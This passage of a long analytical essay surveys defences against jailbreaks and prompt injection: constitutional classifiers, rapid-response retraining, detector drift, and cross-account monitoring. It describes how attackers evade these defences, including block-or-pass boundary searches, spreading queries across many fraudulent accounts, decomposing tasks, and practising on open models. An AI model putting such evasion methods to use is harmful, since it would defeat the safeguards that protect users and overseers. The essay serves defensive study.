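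OpenAI's sixfold improvement and 0.05% failure rate are both for direct injections, which reach the model through the conversation. Attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). For these attacks, *GPT-Red* reports only that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% on several benchmarks. A failure rate just under 3% would be about 60 times higher than 0.05%. Hidden instructions in outside content are the main danger for an agent that reads web pages and email.

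It is less clear how much of this would transfer to jailbreaks that ask for harmful text. A program can often check whether an injection worked, so both sides can train for a long time on a fairly reliable reward. For harmful text, both sides depend on a judge model, and longer training gives them more chances to exploit its mistakes. The published self-play results for harmful text also come mostly from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

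OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals, in tests drawn from real use and human attacks. Self-play may have contributed to these improvements, but so may any other change between the two models. In the alignment section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

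## Can defenders generalize from written rules or a few examples?

Self-play gives a developer plenty of attacks, but mostly of the kinds that its own attacker tends to invent. Developers can also automate their defences without training an attacker. They can have a language model turn written rules into training examples for a safety classifier, which may prepare the classifier for attacks that nobody has tried. Or they can wait for a jailbreak to appear, have a model write hundreds of variants of it, and retrain a filter on those. Waiting lets a few attacks succeed, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the attacker wanted.

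### From a list of rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic trains safety classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of rules about what content a model may and may not produce. The rules on chemical weapons permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

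A model without refusal training then writes requests in every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. A second model removes accidental refusals. To add variety, a program translates the examples, rewords them, or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They added a pool of harmless requests to limit false refusals.

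They trained two classifiers on this data. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the model's answer as it appears. At every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

In the first test of a prototype, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody got all ten answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report looked like a success until Anthropic found a software error that had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

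An improved version refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It used 23.7% more computing power and refused real users' requests 0.38 percentage points more often. That increase, about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. But the jailbreak attempts were static attacks, which usually make a defence look stronger than it is.

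A public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test, because people could adapt to the classifiers. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports that the 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on the demonstration. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

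This isn't clearly worse than the prototype's result. If people found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, 3,000 hours of trying would produce none about 44% of the time.

The demonstration also gave attackers unusually good feedback. A judge model checked whether each answer contained enough detail by comparing it with one from an unprotected model. Anthropic points out that a real criminal could check an answer only by trying to follow it, which is far slower. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them in normal use. The result therefore probably overstates how quickly someone who needs working instructions would succeed.

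### What changed in the 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced some of the older system's failures to its use of separate classifiers for requests and answers. An answer could look harmless without the request. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run.

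To reduce computation, a smaller classifier screens every exchange first and passes only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the larger classifier. A false alarm at this first stage uses some extra computing power but doesn't cause a refusal, so the smaller classifier can be oversensitive.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the protected model's internal activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and for those exchanges the system combines two scores:

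final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining them helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

A system that can stop an answer at any token also has many chances to stop a harmless one. If each token had an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of setting off a false alarm, the system would block about 1% of harmless 1,000-token answers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's score over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word can't trigger a false alarm.

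Human testers attacked each design. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
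| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. But they found too few vulnerabilities to be sure that it is more robust than the other designs. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate. This is stronger evidence of improvement, though the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic changed the questions and payments during testing.

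The improvement in false refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38 points in 2025. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design. The saving in computing power is much larger, since the new system adds only about 1% to what the model needs to run.

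Cunningham and colleagues also mention in a footnote that, with substantial effort and automated tools, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade that lacked the probe. Bounty results are therefore a poor guide to what the most skilled attackers can do, particularly when they have automated part of the search.

### Why rules might generalize better than examples of attacks

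An attacker can phrase a request in any number of ways, but an answer that helps someone make a chemical weapon has to contain certain information, so a classifier that recognizes the information doesn't need to recognize the attack that produced it. Although nobody can list every possible attack, experts can try to list the forbidden content in one field.

This may be why a narrow domain helped here but not in the bomb-making experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained their models on known attacks. But Anthropic's training data also contained known jailbreak styles and machine-invented attacks, so some of the robustness may come from those.

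An attacker can respond by getting the model to disguise its answer, which tends to make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Nikolić and colleagues would call these jailbreak taxes of 56% and 34%. The loss may be larger or smaller with other attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find ones that do less damage. Zhu and colleagues have since tested the automated attack from the UK's AI Security Institute that barely reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy, and found that it got past the deployed biology classifier on 92% to 100% of test prompts.

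Rules are also easier to change than a collection of attacks. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain, though editing the rules well can be slow. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted almost all biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff then spent several weeks rewriting the rules with advice from outside experts, regenerating the training data and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of diverted biology requests fell by about 85%. Requests in fields such as virology and toxicology still went to the weaker model, since the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons.

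A classifier built on a narrow list gives no protection outside that list. A classifier for chemical weapons doesn't block fraud, so stopping fraud depends on the model's own training or another safeguard. Anthropic's published scope for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers excludes scams that don't involve malware, theft from cryptocurrency wallets, and ways around anti-bot checks. Separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful.

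Cybersecurity also shows that content alone can't always reveal whether a request is harmful. Instructions for producing a nerve agent are dangerous whoever reads them, but breaking into a computer network is a legitimate test if the owner has asked for it and a crime if not, and the text may be identical in both cases. Anthropic's rules classify such work as "high-risk dual use" and block it for everyone on Fable 5. Anthropic offers the same underlying model, under the name Mythos, to organizations it has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains this arrangement for the current version. Vetting provides information about the user that no classifier could get from the conversation.

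### Repairing a filter after one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume that some jailbreaks will always get through. They propose that developers watch for new ones and block each one's whole family as soon as they see a few examples.

The repair uses a step the researchers call proliferation. A language model reads one successful jailbreak, summarizes its strategy, and writes new attacks in the same style for other harmful goals. The researchers produced 1,000 of these attacks per strategy and retrained an input filter on them and on harmless requests. They then reset the filter's threshold so that it refused no more often than before on the calibration data.

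The test covered six attack strategies and three target models, including GPT-4o. After the filter was given one example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks using the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on unseen variants of those strategies. If both kinds of attack had worked half the time before, they would now work about 0.2% and 3% of the time. At 3%, an attacker with ten independent tries would still have about a one-in-four chance of succeeding at least once.

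Most of the benefit came from adding variants of the examples. The average attack success rate after retraining was 12% without variants and about 1.3% with the full set. A simpler filter that looked for telltale character patterns also did well on the strategies it had seen, but lost much more of its advantage on the modified versions, presumably because it had learned the wording of the attacks.

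The researchers produced these modified versions themselves, and nobody adapted attacks to the repaired filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows how the repair works might design attacks to evade it. The large gains are for attacks closely related to one the developer has already seen.

Even so, this kind of repair lets the developer learn from an attacker's success too. If the developer notices that a jailbreak worked, it gets a training example from the conversation. The more people use a jailbreak, the more likely the developer is to see it. This doesn't work for open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because the developer sees none of the conversations and can't force anyone to install a new filter.

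### How fast detectors age

How often a filter needs updating depends on how fast attacks change. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

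Retraining the detector every week largely solved the problem. With false alarms held at 0.1%, it missed 4% of jailbreaks without retraining and 0.3% with it. Each week, the detector classified the new requests as harmless or jailbreaks, and was then trained on those labels as though they were correct. This worked as well as having people label every request.

Self-labelling works when attacks change gradually. A slightly altered jailbreak still looks enough like the old ones for the detector to flag it, and training on it helps the detector recognize the next alteration. But if the detector labels a wholly new attack as harmless, it will then train on that wrong label.

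Piet and colleagues therefore added a second method for finding unfamiliar jailbreaks. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request that came with it, tries it on other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the regularly retrained detector. But it caught some new kinds of attack that the detector missed, so it may be more useful for alerting staff than for blocking requests automatically.

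Detectors may go out of date faster against current attacks. The dataset contains jailbreaks that people wrote by hand in 2023, many from a public website where users voted for their favourites. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers weren't adapting to the detector and excluded automated attacks. A program that searches for jailbreaks can make a detector out of date as fast as it finds new kinds of attack, so weekly retraining might be too slow.

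### When repair comes too late

A simple calculation shows what faster repair achieves. Suppose a jailbreak produces r harmful answers a day, each doing harm h, and that the developer takes d days to notice it and f days to fix it. The total harm before the repair is

r × (d + f) × h.

At 20 harmful answers a day, a two-week delay allows 280 and a one-day delay allows 20. If the answers are insults or crude scam emails, a developer might reasonably accept 20 and focus on responding quickly. But even a one-day delay is too long if a single answer could cause a disaster. Peng and colleagues likewise warn against relying on rapid response alone where one harmful output can do substantial damage.

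Many of the worst uses fall in between because they require more than one answer. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone without expertise would need reliable, detailed help with many separate steps to make a chemical or biological weapon, so they concentrate on universal jailbreaks. The more conversations an attacker needs, the more likely monitoring is to catch them. If each harmful conversation independently has a 5% chance of being caught, monitoring will probably miss an attacker who needs only one, but an attacker who needs 50 has about a 92% chance of being caught before finishing. The developer still has to act on the alert, and it can't take back the answers already given.

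Developers have to detect a weakness before they can fix it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a detection method that Anthropic has used since June. After each reply, Claude briefly assesses whether the conversation was harmful and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

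At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms, so the priority score matters a lot. The percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't include misuse that both missed. A jailbreak that changes how the model interprets a request might also affect its assessment of the conversation.

### The June 2026 jailbreak

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, in response to a reported jailbreak, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

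Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the evidence as a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and argued that the same standard would halt almost all new frontier model releases. Anthropic said the government's letter had not explained its concern in detail. The company had already conceded that perfect resistance was probably impossible and that someone would likely find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aimed to limit the effect of narrow jailbreaks, make universal ones require a lot of resources to develop, and catch the rest through monitoring.

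Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code.

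Anthropic explains the episode with what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. In its view, the Amazon technique obtained something from inside this margin but didn't reach the abilities the classifiers are meant to guard. As of June 30, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs Luta Security, agreed after reading the report, which Anthropic had shared. Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying for the assessment. In remarks that Willison collected, Moussouris called the result "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence, because fixing faulty code and testing the repair is ordinary defensive work.

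The jailbreak's narrowness matters less to the argument than it seems to, because a jailbreak that unlocks only one ability could still be very harmful if that ability is dangerous enough. Anthropic's own classification allows for narrow but harmful jailbreaks. The more important finding is that weaker models could do the same things. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the comparison also covered other companies' models and would be fairly easy for others to repeat. The government's reasons are harder to assess without a comparable public account.

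Anthropic still repaired the weakness. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The experiments by Peng and colleagues suggest that protection against variants of the technique would be weaker. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, confirmed the next day that Fable 5 was available again worldwide.

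Anthropic and several other companies have since begun drafting a severity scale, so that developers and governments can agree on which jailbreaks are urgent. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. In Anthropic's published draft, a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, however widely it works. For the most severe class, Anthropic proposes to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity.

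The classifiers have become less intrusive since then. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. On December 5, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relayed a security researcher's complaint that a jailbreak described in July still worked and that Anthropic hadn't replied to emails about it. This is one person's claim on a small news site, but if it is right, the delay came after Anthropic had been told about the problem, so better detection would not have helped.

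## Can defenders make the success signal costly to obtain?

A developer can also make it harder for attackers to learn from its defences. Anyone searching for a jailbreak on the developer's own service needs an account, and the developer decides what each user sees and how long each account stays open. It can return only an answer or a block, with no score. It can also limit how many queries an account sends, close accounts after repeated flags, and look for patterns across many requests.

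Companies already do much of this. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company's policies cover attempts to circumvent its safeguards, automated systems look for violations, and offenders can lose access. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous six months. These totals cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many bans interrupted a search for jailbreaks.

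### What attackers learn from a block

Hiding scores forces attackers to send more queries, but queries are cheap. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February 2026, reports an automated attack that succeeded against two deployed classifiers using only block-or-pass feedback. It cost about $330 for 660,000 queries against one and $210 for 800,000 against the other, or about 0.05 and 0.03 cents per query.

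The bill doesn't include the months of research behind the attack. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help from UK AISI. The bill also doesn't reflect the risk of being banned, because the accounts were exempt. The institute expects that repeated flags would have led to a ban on ordinary accounts. It doubts that better classifiers alone would stop this kind of attack, and recommends monitoring that combines evidence from many requests. Both companies have since developed countermeasures against this particular attack.

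### The price of getting caught

Suppose a service flags a tenth of the 660,000 queries and closes an account after 20 flags. These are assumptions, not figures from the experiment. The search would then use

660,000 × 0.1 / 20 = 3,300 accounts,

each lasting about 200 queries. If an account costs more than 10 cents to set up, the accounts cost more than the queries. At $10 each they would cost $33,000, or 100 times as much as the queries. The number of accounts is proportional to the share of queries flagged, so it would be 330 if the service flagged 1% of them and 16,500 if it flagged half.

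Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed measuring attacks on image filters in this way:

cost = (all queries × cost of a query) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag).

One estimate, based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, is that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. If an account costs $10 and lasts for 20 flags, each flag costs 50 cents, which is 1,000 times the query price in the first of the institute's two cases.

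At least half of the queries in the image attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues examined were flagged, because those attacks weren't designed to avoid flags. That share can fall once attackers have a reason to avoid them. Against a commercial image filter, the researchers reduced the number of flagged queries from 172 to 79. If seven flags closed an account, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25.

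Query limits also mainly increase the number of accounts an attacker needs. With a limit of 1,000 queries per account per day, a search of 660,000 queries would take one account almost two years, but 660 accounts could finish it in a day.

Some attackers can get thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. One reseller ran over 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. A search that needs 3,300 accounts is therefore feasible for a well-organized group, though probably not for a lone amateur.

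The comparison isn't exact, because many of those requests looked harmless individually, whereas a jailbreak search repeatedly triggers flags. Anthropic also connected the accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and internet addresses, and detected one of the campaigns while it was still running.

### Recognizing a search instead of an attack

Monitoring many requests together could make defense easier. A classifier that classifies one input at a time has to detect previously unseen attacks, while a monitor may only need to detect that someone is searching for a jailbreak, because searches for very different attacks can look alike.

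Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, tried this with image classifiers. An attacker who can see only the classifier's labels has to submit many slightly different versions of the same image. Their monitor kept a history of each account's images and measured each new image's average distance from its nearest neighbours in that history. If the distance was too small, the service could close the account. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images, and measured the difficulty of an attack by the number of accounts it needed.

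*Blacklight* (2020) points out that an attacker can evade per-account monitoring by spreading similar images across several accounts. Its own monitor compares each query with recent queries from all users and rejects those that are too similar, so opening more accounts doesn't help. In early tests, attacks against it almost never succeeded.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues then raised attack success from nearly 0% to nearly 100% against four such defences, including both of these. Rejections also show the attacker something about what the monitor flags. Chen and colleagues had suggested closing an account only after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker couldn't tell which query had triggered the ban. However, the service keeps answering the attacker until the account is closed.

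A stricter monitor also flags more harmless users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of a security camera, whose successive stills are nearly identical, so a monitor may mistake them for an attack. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper bounds on how many attacks such monitors can detect at a given false-alarm rate.

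### Monitoring language models across accounts

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-copies of requests that a language model has already refused. Harmless users also reword requests after a false refusal, so a few near-copies are weak evidence of an attack, but hundreds of thousands would be much stronger evidence. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), even an image attack that limits its flagged queries to a few hundred gives defenders plenty of warning.

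Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that works across accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. A program then groups the request with similar ones from other users. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Only a small share of requests reach this last step, so the monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

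They tested the new monitor on cyberattacks that an AI system had divided into harmless-looking tasks for separate accounts. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught between 81% and 87% of attacks while interrupting 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% with a similar false alarm rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one and a false alarm rate of 1.47%, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the ordinary one caught 55%.

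The advantage is useful but modest. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests, but a single block might not have stopped the attacker. If only 1 conversation in 10,000 were harmful, as in the earlier example, the 1.47% rate would mean about 147 interruptions for each harmful conversation. Brown and colleagues also found that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

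The finding most relevant to jailbreaks was accidental. Six testers attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts. The monitor turned out to catch ordinary jailbreaks as well, because the testers reused variants of the same attack under different user names. Automated searches reuse variants on a much larger scale, so they may be easier to spot than the divided cyberattacks.

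Adding up suspicion over time isn't enough by itself. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examined a monitor that did this within single conversations. The monitor missed 2,220 of 2,526 successful jailbreaks, and it was slightly more likely to raise an alarm in conversations without a jailbreak (15.1%) than in those with one (12.1%).

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, instead track what each user has obtained. Experts list the components of a harmful project, such as a phishing kit, and the monitor ticks off each one that appears in any of the user's sessions. It flags the user once the list is complete enough. Harmless sessions in between don't remove ticks, so a patient attacker can't dilute the evidence. But Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker keeps to one user ID, which the companies with 24,000 accounts did not do.

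### When the service cannot link the accounts

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who split a harmful task into requests that are each permissible, when the monitor can't tell which accounts belong together. The paper proves that if attackers can retry and the monitor may block only a small share of harmless requests for the same help, the attackers' chance of success approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. This holds even for an ideal monitor that knows exactly what help each request would provide.

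The reason is that an attacker who gets an answer learns that this kind of request passes, while a service that blocks a request doesn't learn whether it stopped an attacker or a harmless user who wanted the same thing. In simulations, attackers who learned only from answers and blocks succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for attackers who stuck to one approach.

Sun and colleagues also tested ten monitoring policies, allowing each to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same help and 0.5% of other traffic. On new kinds of task for which harmless requests were common, every policy that stayed within those limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them on the second. One of the ten was *TwinGate* (2026), a monitor designed for traffic that a service can't trace to particular users. It had beaten three other defences in its developers' tests.

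This result probably applies less to jailbreak searches. In the attacks that Sun and colleagues studied, each request was acceptable on its own, so the service had nothing to flag. A jailbreak search consists of requests that the service is trying to block, and usually many of them. The result still suggests that monitoring works much better if a service can link an attacker's accounts or make new ones harder to get. Sun and colleagues mention payment, reputation and privacy-preserving credentials as ways to do this, but all of these also make access harder for ordinary users.

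### Practice on models that nobody monitors

An attacker can avoid most of these obstacles by first searching for jailbreaks on an open-weight model. If the model runs on the attacker's own computer, nobody monitors the attempts and there is no account to close. A jailbreak that works on such a model sometimes works on a commercial one too. In CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Matt Fredrikson of the security company Gray Swan AI discusses jailbreaks from small open-weight models that transferred directly to frontier systems. Yin and colleagues' attacker also learned on easier targets before it could beat GPT-5.6.

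Monitoring can detect only the queries that the attacker still has to send to the real target, so it misses this practice. If practice elsewhere replaced 99% of the search in the earlier example, the attacker would need 33 accounts instead of 3,300, or just one if the attack transferred perfectly.

In practice, transfer is unreliable. Debenedetti and colleagues note that image attacks developed on another model draw no flags during development but have limited success, because they don't fit the target exactly. An attacker could try to make a closer copy by training a model on the target's decisions. But this training requires examples of what the target blocks, so the attacker must send the target requests that it will flag. Keeping a safety classifier's files private therefore forces attackers to do at least some of their searching where the company can see it.

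### Researchers who look like attackers

A rule that closes accounts after 20 flags would rarely affect ordinary users. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of their requests, as Anthropic's newest design did in tests, an average user would send about 40,000 requests before reaching 20 flags. But a security researcher who tests the safeguards and has a tenth of their requests flagged would lose their account after about 200, just like the attacker.

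Appeals can correct some of these mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every nine appeals. The number of mistaken bans could be higher, because some people never appeal.

Restricting feedback also makes honest testing harder. An outside tester who sees only a block can't tell which safeguard caused it or whether the last change brought the attack closer to working. A developer that hides this information from everyone may slow criminals, but it may also learn about weaknesses later than it otherwise would.

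Companies can avoid this problem by treating testers differently from other users. Anthropic lets researchers submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks for Fable 5 through a programme on HackerOne, a bug-reporting platform. The UK institute was exempt from bans and would have had trouble sending its 660,000 queries otherwise. A company could also give vetted testers detailed scores that it hides from the public.

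Attackers also want such exemptions, so applicants need careful vetting. Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its arrangements for educational users, security researchers and start-ups, and it has tightened verification for all three.

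## Does the difference in feedback explain the attackers' lead?

In October 2025 people were still better than programs at attacking, and the argument that automation has favoured attackers depends on programs being good at it. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on 29 prompt-injection scenarios covering a range of models and defences. More than 500 people entered their competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes, and in each scenario at least one of them succeeded. An automated search with up to 800 queries per scenario succeeded in 69% of the scenarios.

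That comparison favors the people, because hundreds could try each scenario and only one had to succeed, while the search ran once. The search's results also varied a lot from run to run. If every run had an independent 69% chance in each scenario, at least one of three runs would succeed in about 97% of scenarios, but if the nine failures were too hard for the search, more runs would not help. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

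Better feedback doesn't seem to explain why the human attackers won. They watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran, and then a program told them whether the attack had worked. The automated search also received the agent's output, along with a score from another model, and could use both hundreds of times, which would tire a person. The search may have produced too few new ideas, since Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among its attacks.

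By July 2026, automated attackers had overtaken people in at least one challenge. *GPT-Red* reports that OpenAI's trained attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The targets and scenarios differed from those in the earlier result, so comparing the two doesn't show how fast the change happened. Both results concern prompt injections, where a program can check success, and neither shows whether programs now beat people at getting harmful text out of a model. But they do show that attackers were already ahead of defenders when people still outperformed programs, so automation can't have created the lead, though it may be making it larger or cheaper to exploit.

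Programs overtook people much earlier in attacks on image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues recall that simple algorithms that needed little compute broke image defences far more effectively than any person could. In ordinary computer security, the best attacks still come mostly from human ingenuity, except in simple searches such as password cracking. The feedback explanation would lead us to expect roughly this pattern, because an image attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the loss, and a password cracker knows at once when a guess is right. However, people are also very bad at choosing pixel changes and fairly good at writing persuasive text, which would produce the same pattern.

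*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reliable score isn't enough by itself for an attack to succeed. The researchers gave AI agents the papers and code for 75 image-classifier defences and asked for altered images that would fool each one. Of the 75 defences, 51 were implementations that researchers had published, and 24 were simplified versions written as teaching exercises. A program could measure success on a scale from 0% to 100%, so the agents had close to ideal feedback. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The agent that did best on the real implementations broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises.

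Success was equally easy to check in both sets, so the gap probably came from the difficulty of working with messy research code. Even giving the agents the paper that had already broken a defence didn't help them significantly. Agents have improved a lot since then, and a year later those in *Claudini* used a numerical score to design attacks that beat more than 30 published methods. The tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that how much a score helps depends heavily on how capable the attacker is.

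### Seven explanations compared

Attackers have several other possible advantages. Each would lead one to expect something slightly different.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers get better feedback | Automated attacks do best where a program can check success, and stall where every attempt fails | Both have happened, but agents with near-ideal feedback still failed against most real image defences |
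| The attacker moves last | Defences work until someone adapts to them, and recover when the defender responds | Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked failed in this way, and weekly retraining kept a detector effective against the jailbreaks of 2023 |
| One success is enough | Attackers who learn nothing still succeed by trying often | Repetition alone produced some harmful answers, but long harmful projects need many successes |
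| False refusals limit only the defender | Protection is strongest where few requests are harmless | Biology fits, but companies have also invested most heavily there |
| Defenders invested too little | Protection depends on effort more than on a model's capability | Differences between models fit, but experts have also jailbroken the best-defended models |
| Research rewards attacks | Attack papers are more common, and automated attackers depend on them | Agents did much worse without published methods, but attack papers outnumber defence papers by only 1.24 to 1 |
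| Open models allow free practice | Attacks developed on open models work on closed ones | Some do, though transfer is unreliable |

### How much investment explains

The best evidence for the investment explanation comes from tests in which government experts try to find universal jailbreaks. In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading models released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to get the first model to answer requests about biological misuse and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

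The second model probably wasn't more resistant because it was more intelligent. In a public attack competition, a linear fit to models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, reports that recent models from different companies took about 30 minutes and 5 hours to jailbreak. On a single model, biological requests took about 5 hours and other kinds of harmful request took about 10 minutes.

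Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric", and the 40-fold increase may overstate or understate how much defences improved. The experts broke the first model with an attack that was already public, but had to invent one for the second. If the first developer had blocked that one public attack, its model might have lasted much longer than 10 minutes. But Davies also says attackers develop more sophisticated methods each time defences improve, so the experts were probably more skilled by the second test.

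UK AISI attributes the differences mainly to the effort and resources that companies put into their safeguards. It is well placed to judge because it tests those safeguards with the companies, but its report gives no spending figures. The weak correlation with capability makes capability a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that investment was the cause.

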